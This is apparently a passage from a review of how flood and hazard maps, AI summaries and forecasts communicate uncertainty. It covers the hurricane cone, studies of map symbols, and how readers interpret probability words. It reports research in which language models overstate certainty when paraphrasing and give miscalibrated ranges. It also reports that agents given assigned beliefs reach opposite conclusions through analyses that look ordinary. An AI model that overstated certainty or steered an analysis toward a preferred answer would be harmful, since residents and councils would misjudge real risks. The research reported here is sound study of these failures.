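The evaluator's criteria came from five map experts, who each chose the eight they thought most important from a list of 16. The final eight were information density, differentiation of hazards, visual hierarchy, interpretable symbols, a clear base map, orientation, readable labels and a clear legend. None of these concerns uncertainty, and all five experts wanted less clutter. A hatched strip marking unsurveyed slopes would therefore earn no points for showing where data is missing, and might lose some for clutter.

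Some participants worried that the automatic filtering might leave out important details, and some found small creeks and local roads harder to see. Several saw the two kinds of map as complementary, with the simple one for quick understanding and the official one as a detailed reference.

Fixed rules, enforced by ordinary code, prevent the system's agents from changing the hazard zones, their categories or the meaning of each category. The agents can't, for example, move the flood line or merge two depth classes to make the map look tidier. If the official data had a category for land that nobody has assessed, the same rules should preserve it. But if the official data don't record any uncertainty, the new map won't show any either, and its clearer design may make the boundary look more certain. Wu and colleagues list communicating uncertainty among the topics for future work on other hazards,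 such as tsunamis and wildfires.

### Summaries that drop the qualifications

The text accompanying a map often includes qualifications that are hard to show on the map itself, and many people now read such text through an AI summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the original, such as a result from one group of patients restated as a claim about patients in general. Three of the models, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones.

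The models in that study date from early 2025 or before. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and measured changes in certainty directly. In one example, a radiology report listed lung disease as one of several possible explanations for what the X-ray showed. A small open model rewrote the sentence to present the disease as the definite cause.

To measure such changes in large numbers, the researchers gave another language model the original and the rewrite without saying which was which, and asked which expressed more certainty. They repeated each comparison with the order reversed. The study's 129 human judges often disagreed about such comparisons. The model's answers were closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's were, so the overall rates are more reliable than any single answer.

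Five models changed the certainty of 37.5 to 64% of the sentences they paraphrased from scientific papers, and of 44 to 75% when they rewrote the sentences as newspaper reports. Human writers changed it in 24% of their published news versions, although the comparison is rough because they had different information and aims. Most models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it.

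A larger model helped in some cases. On the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the sentences, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The largest GPT model changed 46%, no better than the smallest at 44%. Rewriting can also add doubt. About two thirds of the largest GPT model's changes made the finding sound less certain.

A report may be rewritten several times before it reaches a resident, for instance as an AI-written summary, then a press release, then a chatbot's answer. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having models repeatedly paraphrase their own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of sentences from radiology reports in 20% of cases after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round.

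Asking the model to be careful is a weak remedy. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, models were about twice as likely to overgeneralise when asked for accuracy as when simply asked for a summary. Belem and colleagues had more success telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the share of sentences whose certainty changed from 64% to 42% on the newspaper task and from 51% to 40% in paraphrases. The last instruction also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. That removes the average bias, but a reader of a single summary still has roughly a 40% chance of getting the wrong level of certainty.

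Researchers don't yet know why models do this. Belem and colleagues checked whether models strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful link. Models may have learnt the confident style of science journalism, or their training may have favoured answers that sound decisive. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions phrased as unqualified generalisations more highly than lay people or experts did. A model that rates such sentences more highly may also be more likely to write them.

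AI tools may already be removing expressions of uncertainty from what scientists publish. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts of machine-learning papers from before and after language models came into wide use. Words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, while assertive words such as "show" and "demonstrate" hardly changed. The timing fits AI-assisted writing, but the comparison can't establish the cause.

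None of these experiments used flood reports or notes on maps. Radiology reports may be the closest comparison, since they also describe one case in carefully graded terms of certainty. Models changed the certainty of 12.5 to 38% of the radiology sentences, which is clearly a smaller share than for scientific findings but still too large for a safety warning.

### Ranges without a calculation

Language models also give uncertainty ranges that no one has calculated. When asked to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 answered about 4.76 million and added, unprompted, a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. The range looks like a prediction interval but has no stated probability, so the reader can't tell whether such ranges miss the true value one time in ten or one time in three.

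The example comes from *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), which measured how often such ranges contain the true number. It asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about numbers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's silver supply shortfall. The models could first search a collection of earlier news articles.

None of the models came close to 90% coverage. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, covered 79.1% of the true values, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. The models therefore missed the true value two to four times as often as they should have.

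Coverage was lower still when the prompt asked for an interval without naming a confidence level, which is how most people would ask. It fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most models also did worse on large numbers, covering more than 80% of the true values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, a range that includes many house prices.

Since very wide intervals would always contain the truth, Qin and Andriushchenko also used a score that penalises width. For a 90% interval, the score is the logarithm of the upper limit divided by the lower one, plus, if the interval misses the true value, 20 times the logarithmic distance from that value to the nearest limit. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model predicts that the water will be 0.2 to 0.8 metres deep, and the true depth is 1 metre. The width contributes ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 and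 the miss 20 × ln(1 / 0.8) = 4.46, for a total of 5.85. An interval of 0.1 to 1.2 metres would have scored better, at ln(1.2 / 0.1) = 2.48, because it contains the true depth. Some models did badly on both width and accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave fairly wide intervals that contained only 68% of the true values.

The ranges still contain some information, because all the models tended to give wider ones when their estimates were further from the truth. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and the newest in the test date from early 2026, so today's are probably better calibrated. But users can't assume that a new model's "90% range" contains the true value 90% of the time without comparing such ranges with known answers.

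Asking a model for an interval with a higher confidence level may not help. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), models estimated quantities that people normally work out by rough reasoning. As the requested confidence rose, the share of intervals that contained the true value often levelled off well below the target. Conformal prediction could correct the intervals, but it needs a set of similar questions with known answers, which a resident asking about one street doesn't have.

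### Choices that the reader never sees

Even a properly calculated interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the analyst's choice of method. In an invented example, a council asks how much less houses near the river sell for, and three AI agents analyse the same sales records. One counts every house within 200 metres of the water and finds a discount of 8%, give or take 2 points. Another uses the official flood zone and finds 3%, give or take 2. The third uses the flood zone but excludes new buildings, and finds no discount, give or take 2. All three choices are defensible. The council receives only one of these reports, so it sees a margin of 2 points and doesn't learn that another reasonable method could have changed the estimate by as much as 8 points.

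Independent teams of human researchers regularly reach conflicting conclusions when they test the same hypothesis on the same dataset. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 copies of the AI agent Claude Code six hypotheses about financial markets and ten years of trading data for a single fund. The agents disagreed about as much as human teams do, although models trained to give the best answer might all have settled on the same method.

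Some of the variation is random. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a language model's analysis can change between runs with identical settings. Someone who asks once sees only one of the possible results. The paper recommends running the analysis many times, using models from at least two companies.

The spread also depends on who is asking and how. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers assigned agents opposing prior beliefs on questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology. Given the same data, the agents tried different kinds of analysis and often reported opposite conclusions. This shows that an agent can reach either answer through steps that look like ordinary analysis. The researchers gave the agents explicit roles, so the study doesn't measure how far a homeowner's leading question would shift the result.

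In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers gave every AI analyst the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate, but varied the model and the prompt. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which discusses the experiment, 86% of the reports passed an independent AI review of their methods. Among those reports, the choice of model and assigned role still shifted the results. Someone who wants a particular answer could therefore generate dozens of acceptable analyses and publish the most convenient one, and checking each report for errors wouldn't prevent this.

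There is less evidence for maps. *GISclaw* (2026), a mapping agent, ran one test task repeatedly with the same strong model, and the maps scored 1, 3 or 5 for task completion. The missing and misordered steps that Pothuri and colleagues found also change a map without leaving a visible trace. Their test scores only the output file, so it gives agents no credit for telling the user about a doubtful step and can't measure how often they do so.

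Because AI makes analyses easy to run, it also offers a partial remedy. An agent can run every defensible version of an analysis and report the full range of results, much as an ensemble does for a flood forecast. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis, and *When AI Analysts Disagree* proposes a version for AI agents. In the house-price example, the council would then see discounts from 0 to 8% and could ask which definition of "near the river" suits its decision.

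Such a spread includes only the choices somebody thought to list. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* sorted its agents' decisions into a fixed set of categories, and about a third of the 1,120 decisions did not fit. At least one of these unclassified decisions was enough to change the conclusion.

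## Showing uncertainty on a map

Calculating uncertainty helps residents only if they can read it on the map. Cartographers have tested ways of mapping uncertainty in user studies since the early 1990s. *How to Assess Visual Communication of Uncertainty?* (Kinkeldey, MacEachren and Schiewe, 2014) reviewed 44 of these studies and sorted the designs by three choices every map-maker faces.

Uncertainty can go on the same map as the data or on a second map beside it. A second map leaves the first uncluttered, but readers have to look back and forth. On a single map, the map-maker can alter the existing symbols, for instance by fading the blue of a flood zone, or add new ones, such as hatching over the zone. Altered symbols save space, but a reader may take pale blue for shallow water. The map can also be static, animated or interactive, for instance with a button that switches between the flood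 depths and their uncertainty.

### What each design asks of the reader

| Design | What the map shows | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzziness | Blurred edges or symbols where the data are doubtful | Recognise blur as doubt and compare degrees of it |
| Transparency | Doubtful areas that fade into the background | Tell a faint colour from a low value |
| Bivariate palette | One colour property for the value, another for its uncertainty | Look up both in a square legend and combine them mentally |
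| Value-suppressing palette | Fewer distinct colours where uncertainty is high | Use a fan-shaped legend and accept that some areas have no readable value |
| Pixel map | Districts filled with small squares, each coloured for one possible value | Judge the mixture: even colour means certain, speckled means uncertain |
| Small multiples | Several possible maps side by side | Find what changes from one map to the next |
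| Animated outcomes | One possible map after another | Watch long enough to judge how often something happens |
| Quantile dotplot | A stack of dots, each an equally likely outcome | Count the dots beyond a threshold |

Correll, Moritz and Heer introduced the value-suppressing palette in 2018. In a typical version, districts with the most reliable estimates can have any of eight colours. As uncertainty grows, neighbouring colours merge to leave four, then two, then one, so the least reliable districts all look the same. The legend is fan-shaped, with uncertainty increasing from the wide outer edge towards the point. A reader could tell a poverty rate of 12% from one of 15% in a populous district, but might see only "high" or "low" in a district where few people answered the survey. *Reframing Spatial Uncertainty Visualisation with a Layered Grammar of Graphics* (2026) also describes a gentler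 palette, which keeps a single range of colours and weakens them as uncertainty grows.

A quantile dotplot shows a probability as dots that readers can count. If the 20 flood runs for the clinic were drawn as 20 dots in order of water depth, a councillor could count the three runs in which the water reaches site A. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) lists quantile dotplots and animated outcomes among the effective ways to show one uncertain quantity. But a map shows thousands of quantities at once, so a dotplot has to sit beside the map or open when somebody clicks on a place.

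### Blur, paleness and other symbols

In 2012, Alan MacEachren and colleagues tested which symbols people naturally associate with uncertainty. According to Kinkeldey and colleagues, fuzziness ranked highest, followed closely by a point's position (further from the centre meant less certain) and lightness (paler meant less certain). Transparency scored above average, but reactions to it varied widely. Saturation, the purity of a colour, scored in the middle. People read saturation, hue, orientation and shape less accurately than most other symbols.

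Most of the other studies in the review also found saturation a weak choice. They disagree more about hue, which the review recommends along with lightness and transparency. In a 2016 experiment on escaping a forest fire, Cheong and colleagues found that people under time pressure judged most accurately with hue, ahead of text, borders, lightness and transparency. Different hues are easy to tell apart but have no natural order from certain to uncertain. Hue may therefore work well for a few categories explained in a legend, but badly for symbols that people must understand without one.

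Researchers also disagree about whether light or dark shading should mean "uncertain". Several studies found that people expect pale areas to be uncertain, and pale shading also makes those areas less noticeable. But Leitner and Buttenfield (2000) got the most accurate answers when they made uncertain areas darker. Dark shading draws attention to uncertain areas, which suits a surveyor deciding where to measure next better than a resident looking for the flood zone.

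People can distinguish only a few levels of uncertainty. In experiments with lines, they could tell apart up to four levels of grey or blur but only three of dashing. People had low accuracy in reading an early map that used 225 colours to combine 15 levels of data with 15 of uncertainty. Kinkeldey's design, a grid of noisy lines over the map, worked for up to six levels.

A developer who chooses a map style from user ratings could end up with one that people misread. In one study, people preferred saturation although they did badly with it, and in another they preferred dashing. People's confidence was a better guide than their preferences, since they were usually more confident with the designs they read more accurately.

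Most comparisons found little difference between one combined map and two maps side by side. In one study using environmental data, all ten participants found the tasks easy with two maps, but only five did with a combined map that showed uncertainty as whiteness. In another study, two maps worked less well when people had to rank several places, perhaps because they had to remember more while looking back and forth. Animation rarely worked better than a static map. Blenkinsop and colleagues found that a static greyscale map worked better than an animated series of random possible outcomes, although they thought animation gave a good first impression of the uncertainty.

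Only one of the 44 studies dealt exclusively with uncertain location, and none dealt exclusively with uncertain time. Most dealt with uncertainty in the mapped value, so they provide limited evidence on how to draw a flood boundary that might be ten metres out. Many also tested students, who are probably more used to reading graphs than the average house buyer.

### Making doubtful patterns hard to see

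A reader may read the uncertainty of every district correctly and still be misled by the overall pattern. Suppose a map shows a cluster of dark districts with high cancer rates, but each rate is based on only a handful of cases. The cluster may be due to chance, so a good uncertainty map should make it hard to see.

Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Colour Blinded by the Noise* with a version of the colour-blindness test in which a digit is hidden among coloured dots. Each image contained about 1,000 dots, each standing for one district with an uncertain value. The researchers varied how much the digit's dots differed from the background and how uncertain each dot's value was. The 137 participants looked at 125 images and either named a digit or said they couldn't see one. The researchers compared these answers with statistical tests of whether the digit's dots really differed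 from the rest.

On the bivariate maps, greater uncertainty had no detectable effect on how often people saw the digit. These maps hid doubtful patterns no better than ordinary maps that left the uncertainty out. The colours showed the uncertainty, but people could still see the pattern. To discount a doubtful pattern, readers would have to notice it, look up its uncertainty and then persuade themselves not to believe it.

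Pixel maps did better, with each step up on a five-step uncertainty scale roughly halving the odds that someone would see the digit. A version that blended the possible values into one colour per dot worked about as well, but the blended colours no longer matched the legend. Both versions showed too much of the digit when uncertainty was high and too little when it was low.

At the highest uncertainty, the value-suppressing palette gave all the dots the same colour. This hid the digit completely, even in images where the difference was large enough for the statistical tests to detect. At lower levels of uncertainty, the palette had little effect unless the digit was already faint. However, the experiment couldn't test the main purpose of such palettes, which is to direct attention from unreliable districts to reliable ones on the same map, because all the dots in an image were equally uncertain.

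An earlier experiment came closer to doing so. *Taken By Surprise?* (Ndlovu, Shrestha and Harrison, 2023) asked 300 people to pick the five best or worst counties on a map of the United States. One group had an ordinary map of rates. Another had a map of "surprise", which measures how far a county's rate differs from the expected rate and gives less weight to extreme rates in small populations. The third had a map that combined rates and surprise in a value-suppressing palette.

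With vaccination data, people using the value-suppressing palette were better at picking the best counties, but those using the ordinary map were better at finding the worst. With poverty data, all three groups were about equally good at finding the worst rates. The palette muted high rates in counties with few people, as intended. But many participants used only one or two of the three measures (rate, surprise and population), and some read dark green as a high rate and dark brown as a low one, which can be wrong on the surprise and value-suppressing maps. People in a pilot study had responded to the vaccination map with their opinions about vaccines, so the researchers relabelled the data as sales figures. Maps of contested subjects may therefore be harder to read than these results suggest.

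Software can also make a value-suppressing map misleading by choosing the uncertainty scale automatically. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) shows two such maps of the same data, which has low uncertainty. The trend is clear on one map but has almost vanished on the other, where the scale ends at the largest uncertainty in the data. This makes the least certain districts look unreliable even though their values are fairly precise. An AI system that writes mapping code and keeps the default scale could do this without producing an error. It is safer to work out beforehand how much uncertainty would matter for the decision and set the scale to match.

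### How uncertainty changes decisions

Changing what people notice on a map can also change what they choose. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* warns that designs for showing uncertainty are never neutral. In *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, 34 people played helicopter pilots in the Swiss Alps and chose among six landing sites. A good site had a gentle slope and was close to the person in distress but far enough from cables and ski lifts. On half the maps, black dots marked areas where the slope might differ from the mapped value by more than 5 degrees. Half the participants had only 25 seconds per map.

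Participants chose an acceptable site 89% of the time, and neither the dots showing uncertainty nor the time limit made a detectable difference. But the dots changed which acceptable site they chose, making the odds of picking a flatter one further from the person nearly four times as high. With the dots, participants also took about two seconds longer and felt slightly less sure. Those with the time limit didn't report more stress than the others, so the experiment may be a poor guide to a real emergency.

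The researchers attribute the change to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain. They cite an earlier study by Hope and Hunter, in which people often chose regions with low uncertainty even when other ones were better. A council might likewise reject a suitable building site only because nobody has surveyed it well. Whether that is reasonable caution or an expensive mistake depends on how likely the site is to flood and what a survey would cost.

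Fygenson and colleagues found a different effect in three experiments with 923 people in total. Participants played electricity grid operators deciding whether to cut the power before strong winds could start a fire. They saw a line chart of the forecast wind speed and its range, and learned how confident the forecasters were. Under the payment rules, cutting the power was worthwhile if the chance of dangerous wind was above 35%.

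In the first experiment, a caption saying that the forecasters had low confidence made people more likely to cut the power when the chance was 25%, and less likely when it was 50% or 75%. Both changes would have cost them money on average. People seem to have taken low confidence as a reason to doubt the chart, even when it gave them good reason to cut the power. A "low confidence" label on a high-risk street in a flood map could therefore make residents less likely to protect their homes.

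In the next two experiments, blur, transparency or colour showed the forecasters' confidence, either in a small icon or on the forecast itself. Several of these designs affected decisions about as much as the written caption did. People rated text as a more natural sign of uncertainty than blurred or transparent icons. This qualifies MacEachren's result for fuzziness, because he compared symbols only with each other. Red, amber and green icons strongly suggested a level of danger, so a green "high confidence" icon could reassure people about a forecast of extreme wind.

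Blurring the edges of a range also makes it look wider, so the researchers instead put a grey fog of constant width around the range and made the fog darker when confidence was low. On a flood map, blurring the edge to show low confidence could likewise make the edge seem to move.

### How the hurricane cone is made

The best-known picture of uncertainty on a map is probably the hurricane "cone of uncertainty", which the US National Hurricane Center has published since 2002. It shows where the centre of a storm will probably go over the next five days, and it widens because forecasts are less accurate further ahead.

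The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2026) defines the cone as the area swept out by a series of circles, one at each forecast position of the storm's centre, such as its expected position in 24 hours. Each circle is large enough to contain two-thirds of the Center's forecast errors for that lead time over the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles (72 kilometres) at 24 hours, 95 at three days and 200 (370 kilometres) at five days.

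The width therefore depends on the Center's past errors, and an erratic hurricane gets as wide a cone as a predictable one. The cone also shows only the likely path of the storm's centre, although wind, rain and flooding can extend hundreds of kilometres from it.

Each circle is sized so that the storm's centre will be outside it at the forecast hour in about a third of forecasts. The centre may still be inside the cone. If a storm follows the forecast path but runs a day late, it will miss Thursday's circle but still be in the area that the earlier circles cover. This makes it hard to work out from the circles alone how likely the whole path is to stay inside the cone. The National Hurricane Center's archived page *NHC Graphics Product Descriptions* put that chance at about 60 to 70% for the full five days, based on past storms.

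### What people think the cone means

*Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (2007) examined how people misread the cone during the 2004 hurricane season. More recently, University of Miami researchers surveyed over 2,800 people in Florida. WUSF (2022), a public broadcaster, reported that 44% thought the cone showed the size of the storm and 40% thought it showed where damage would occur. Only 18% answered all five questions about the cone correctly.

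Both mistakes are understandable, because the cone looks like an object that grows as it moves, and on most other maps a shaded area shows where something is. People with experience of hurricanes did better, but more education didn't reliably help. Henson (2026) reports in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season* that better-educated people were sometimes more likely to misread parts of the graphic.

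Nearly half of those surveyed also thought that the cone contained every path the storm might take. Researchers call this belief the containment effect. It makes the edge of the cone look like a safety line, much like the edge of a solid blue flood zone. Several experiments have found that people see little risk just outside the cone, even though the risk there is almost the same as just inside.

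In 2022, Hurricane Ian flooded places well outside the forecast cone, as far south as Naples. The storm's centre came ashore near Fort Myers after moving towards the right-hand edge of the cone, less than 36 hours after the central forecast had pointed to Tampa Bay. Even a perfect forecast of the centre's path would not have shown people in Naples that they were in danger, because the cone doesn't show flooding.

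Data journalists interviewed for *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) suggested colouring the map by the probability of hurricane-force winds, or drawing all the paths from about 1,000 simulations. Simulated paths have no hard edge that readers could mistake for the boundary of the safe area. But readers have to work out which path is most likely, and Fygenson and colleagues cite evidence that people trust displays of several forecasts less than a simple summary.

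The National Hurricane Center (2026) takes another approach in its maps of flooding from the sea, where the colour at each place shows a depth that the water has only a 10% chance of exceeding. The Center accounts for the uncertainty before drawing the map, so a resident needs to read only one number, a reasonable worst case for that address. But no single storm would necessarily reach the mapped depth everywhere, so an emergency planner who added up all the flooded homes could overestimate the damage.

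### The 2026 cones

The standard cone changed in 2026 to show warnings inland as well as on the coast, after storms such as Helene in 2024 did much of their damage far from the sea. Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* reports that the inland version helped people see which areas were under a watch but didn't change how much risk they perceived. This result doesn't show that people understood the cone itself any better.

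The Atlantic cone also became about 4 to 8% smaller at most lead times because forecasts have improved. This could make the containment effect more harmful, since more people will now be outside the cone, where a third of storm positions are still expected to fall.

The Center is also testing a cone with a different shape. Timing errors, where a storm moves faster or slower than forecast, tend to be larger than errors to the left or right. The experimental cone therefore replaces circles, which extend equally in all directions, with ellipses, which can be longer in the direction of travel. It also aims to cover 90% of forecast errors instead of two-thirds. Robbie Berg, a meteorologist at the Center, told Henson that the change makes the cone longer but not much wider.

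It is unclear what the 90% refers to. The National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* (2026) states that the axes of each ellipse come from the 90th percentile of the timing errors and of the sideways errors, and that the storm's centre should be inside each ellipse 90% of the time. The official notice, the National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics* (2026), repeats both statements without explaining how they relate.

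An ellipse drawn from separate 90% limits on a storm's timing and sideways errors would usually contain the storm's centre less than 90% of the time. If the two errors are unrelated, both will be within their limits in only about 81 of 100 forecasts. Those limits form a rectangle, and the ellipse cuts off its corners. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the ellipse would contain the centre only about 74% of the time, and its axes would have to be about 30% longer to reach 90%.

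Real forecast errors may be related or have a different distribution, and the Center may have made an adjustment that neither document mentions. The Center could settle the question by publishing how often the storm's centre was inside the ellipses in its five-year record. The Miami Herald's *Hurricane cone of uncertainty will look a little different in 2026* (2026) gives a third meaning, describing the new cone as having a 90% chance of containing the storm's path. Even if a storm has a 90% chance of being inside the ellipse at each separate time, the chance that it stays inside the cone throughout may be higher or lower than 90%.

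The Center invited public comments on the experimental cone until 30 November 2026. Comments can show whether people like the cone, but the studies of saturation and dashing found that liking a design is weak evidence of reading it correctly. There appears to be no published experiment yet on whether the 90% cone reduces the containment effect. The cone should lead to fewer surprises about where the storm's centre goes, but people who mistake its edge for a safe boundary may trust that edge more if they hear that the cone is 90% reliable.

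### Choosing a design for a task and a reader

An AI map-maker can often ask what a map is for, or infer it from the conversation, which helps because the best design depends heavily on the task. Kinkeldey and colleagues suggest distinguishing between looking up values, answering a defined question such as where to build, and exploring data without a fixed question.

A home buyer usually wants to know the flood risk at one address, which a coloured palette for a whole county shows only indirectly. The system could give the chance that water will reach the house, perhaps with a dotplot, and use the map to show how that chance changes nearby. Shading that fades gradually with probability would avoid the hard edge that causes trouble with the cone. If the buyer mainly wants to know how bad a flood could get, a worst-case depth like the one on the Center's flood maps is simpler.

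A council looking for clusters or trends across many districts needs a map on which weak patterns are hard to see. The best evidence favours pixel maps for this, although researchers have tested them with hidden digits rather than real planning decisions. A value-suppressing palette is a reasonable alternative if the system fixes the scale in advance and explains the legend. A bivariate palette is a poor choice here, even though it displays all the information.

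In interviews by Slocum and colleagues, people with a scientific background preferred added symbols, which made detailed analysis easier, while less experienced people preferred colour and transparency, which gave a better overview. A separate uncertainty map, or a button to switch to one, also makes sense for specialists who need to inspect the uncertainty itself, since they have time to compare it with the main map.

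Several studies in the review suggest that added symbols are better at showing differences in kind, such as "surveyed" versus "not surveyed", than differences in degree. Hatching is therefore a sensible way to show all readers which slopes the radar couldn't observe. Fading the blue there would make flooding look unlikely when its likelihood is unknown.

In an emergency, people have only a few seconds to look at a map, so each added detail leaves less time for the others. *Cluttered TV Weather Warnings Can Distract from Life-saving Details* (Parker, 2025) reports on an experiment at the University at Albany in which, when an on-screen warning was visually complex, people spent less time reading what to do. An evacuation map probably shouldn't include a detailed uncertainty layer, but mapmakers can account for uncertainty by drawing the boundary of the evacuation zone cautiously.

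Some studies conflict because the researchers measured success differently. A design that blurs or merges colours will score badly if people are tested on reading the value and uncertainty of each district, but it may score well if they are tested on whether a chance pattern fools them. Mason and colleagues argue that most experiments have used the first kind of test, and that this has discouraged designs that hide unreliable patterns. An AI system that followed the most common recommendations in this literature would also tend to avoid those designs.

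Their experiment also suggests a check that an automatic map evaluator could run before anyone sees the map. The evaluator would redraw the map on the same scale, but with much larger uncertainty in the data. If the main pattern stands out just as clearly, the design doesn't show a casual reader how far to trust the pattern.

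## Stating uncertainty in words and numbers, and its effect on trust

Most maps come with a sentence or two of explanation, and many estimates reach the public only as a sentence. The engineer in the clinic example put site A's chance of flooding at "roughly 15%, or much higher with a blocked culvert". Someone preparing the council's papers might shorten this to "flooding is unlikely". Whether this helps the councillors depends on how they interpret "unlikely", and on whether admitting uncertainty would make them distrust the estimate or the engineer.

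### What "likely" means to different readers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives fixed meanings to words such as "very likely". Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these words as the panel intends. They showed 223 people from a university community in Illinois 13 sentences taken or adapted from the panel's 2007 report, and asked what probability the panel had in mind. Some participants saw only the sentences. Others could also open the panel's table of definitions. The rest saw a numerical range in the sentence itself, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)".

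| Phrase | IPCC definition | Typical (median) answer without numbers in the sentence | Typical answer with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical answer was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". People also differed widely, and a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Age, sex and views on climate change did not explain these differences, and the table of definitions helped only slightly.

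The results for the two negative phrases are probably worse than they would be for ordinary text. To get enough examples, the researchers reversed some of the panel's sentences, which left three of the six negative ones with a double negative. One stated that it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent.

People outside Illinois also misread the positive phrases. Budescu, Por and colleagues ran a similar test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. According to Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, people in every sample gave estimates closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%. Those readers would expect the event not to happen about three times in ten, but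 the IPCC meant less than one time in ten.

Official definitions of "likely" differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 66 to 100% for the IPCC, 66 to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60 to 90% for NATO.

Some specialists use "likely" for much lower probabilities. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked people who use Scotland's avalanche forecasts what "triggering is likely" meant. Their answers ranged from below 10% to 100%. Of 19 professional forecasters, ten put it at 50% or less, including one who put it at 8%.

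The low answers are understandable. The official scale uses "likely" for days of high danger, and Jamieson and colleagues had earlier estimated the chance of setting off an avalanche on such a day at 10% at most. A 10% chance may seem too high to call "unlikely" when the event could kill you. A flood forecaster and a home buyer could misunderstand each other in the same way.

A language model learns words like "likely" from climate reports, avalanche bulletins and everyday conversation, so it could use them in any of these senses. Models also often change how certain a sentence sounds when they paraphrase it, as the experiments on AI summaries found. A developer could train a model to use one fixed scale, but that would not be enough, because the IPCC's readers still disagree about what the words mean even though it uses a fixed scale.

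### Adding numbers, or using only numbers

Putting the numerical range in the sentence helps readers interpret terms like "very likely" as they are officially defined. In the Illinois experiment, it reduced the share of answers outside the official definition from 53% to 41%. In the international study, the share of answers that matched the definition of "very likely" rose from about 19% to 37%.

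Even so, most people who read "very likely (greater than 90%)" gave a lower figure. Budescu partly blames the definitions, which are more extreme than everyday usage. Ranges based on how Americans use the words matched around 40% of answers in Australia and Britain, compared with 26% for the official ranges. Some readers may also have doubted the claim and given their own estimate instead of the stated one.

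EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that researchers agree in criticising the use of words alone to express uncertainty, but agree less on whether words are still useful alongside a number. Budescu recommends giving both, partly because some readers prefer words and others prefer numbers.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 people and an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. One group read that it was "likely" that half would survive (or, in another version, die). A second group read "likely" followed by "a 60% - 90% chance", and a third read only the numbers. Other participants read the same forecast with "unlikely" and a range of 10 to 40%. Numbers alone worked as well as words with numbers, and both worked better than words alone.

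Adding words to a number can make it harder to understand. Mandel and Irwin describe a medical experiment in which people overestimated the risk of side effects far more when they read "common" next to "up to 1 in 10" than when they saw only the number. Words can also imply advice. A 15% chance of flooding could be described as "unlikely to flood", which suggests building without protection, or as "some chance of flooding", which suggests raising the floor.

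Writers tend to prefer stating uncertainty in words, although readers tend to prefer numbers. In one study of US National Weather Service tweets, 99.9% of the forecasts that expressed a probability did so in words. Some writers doubt that the public can handle numbers, some find words easier to produce, and a vague forecast is also harder to prove wrong. Words aren't easier to produce for software that has already calculated a probability.

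### Percentages, frequencies and ranges

A percentage is clear only if the reader knows what it refers to. A 15% chance of flooding might apply to one year or to the whole life of a building. A "once-in-a-century" flood has a 1% chance in any given year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, if the years are independent. The 30-year figure is probably more useful to someone about to buy a house.

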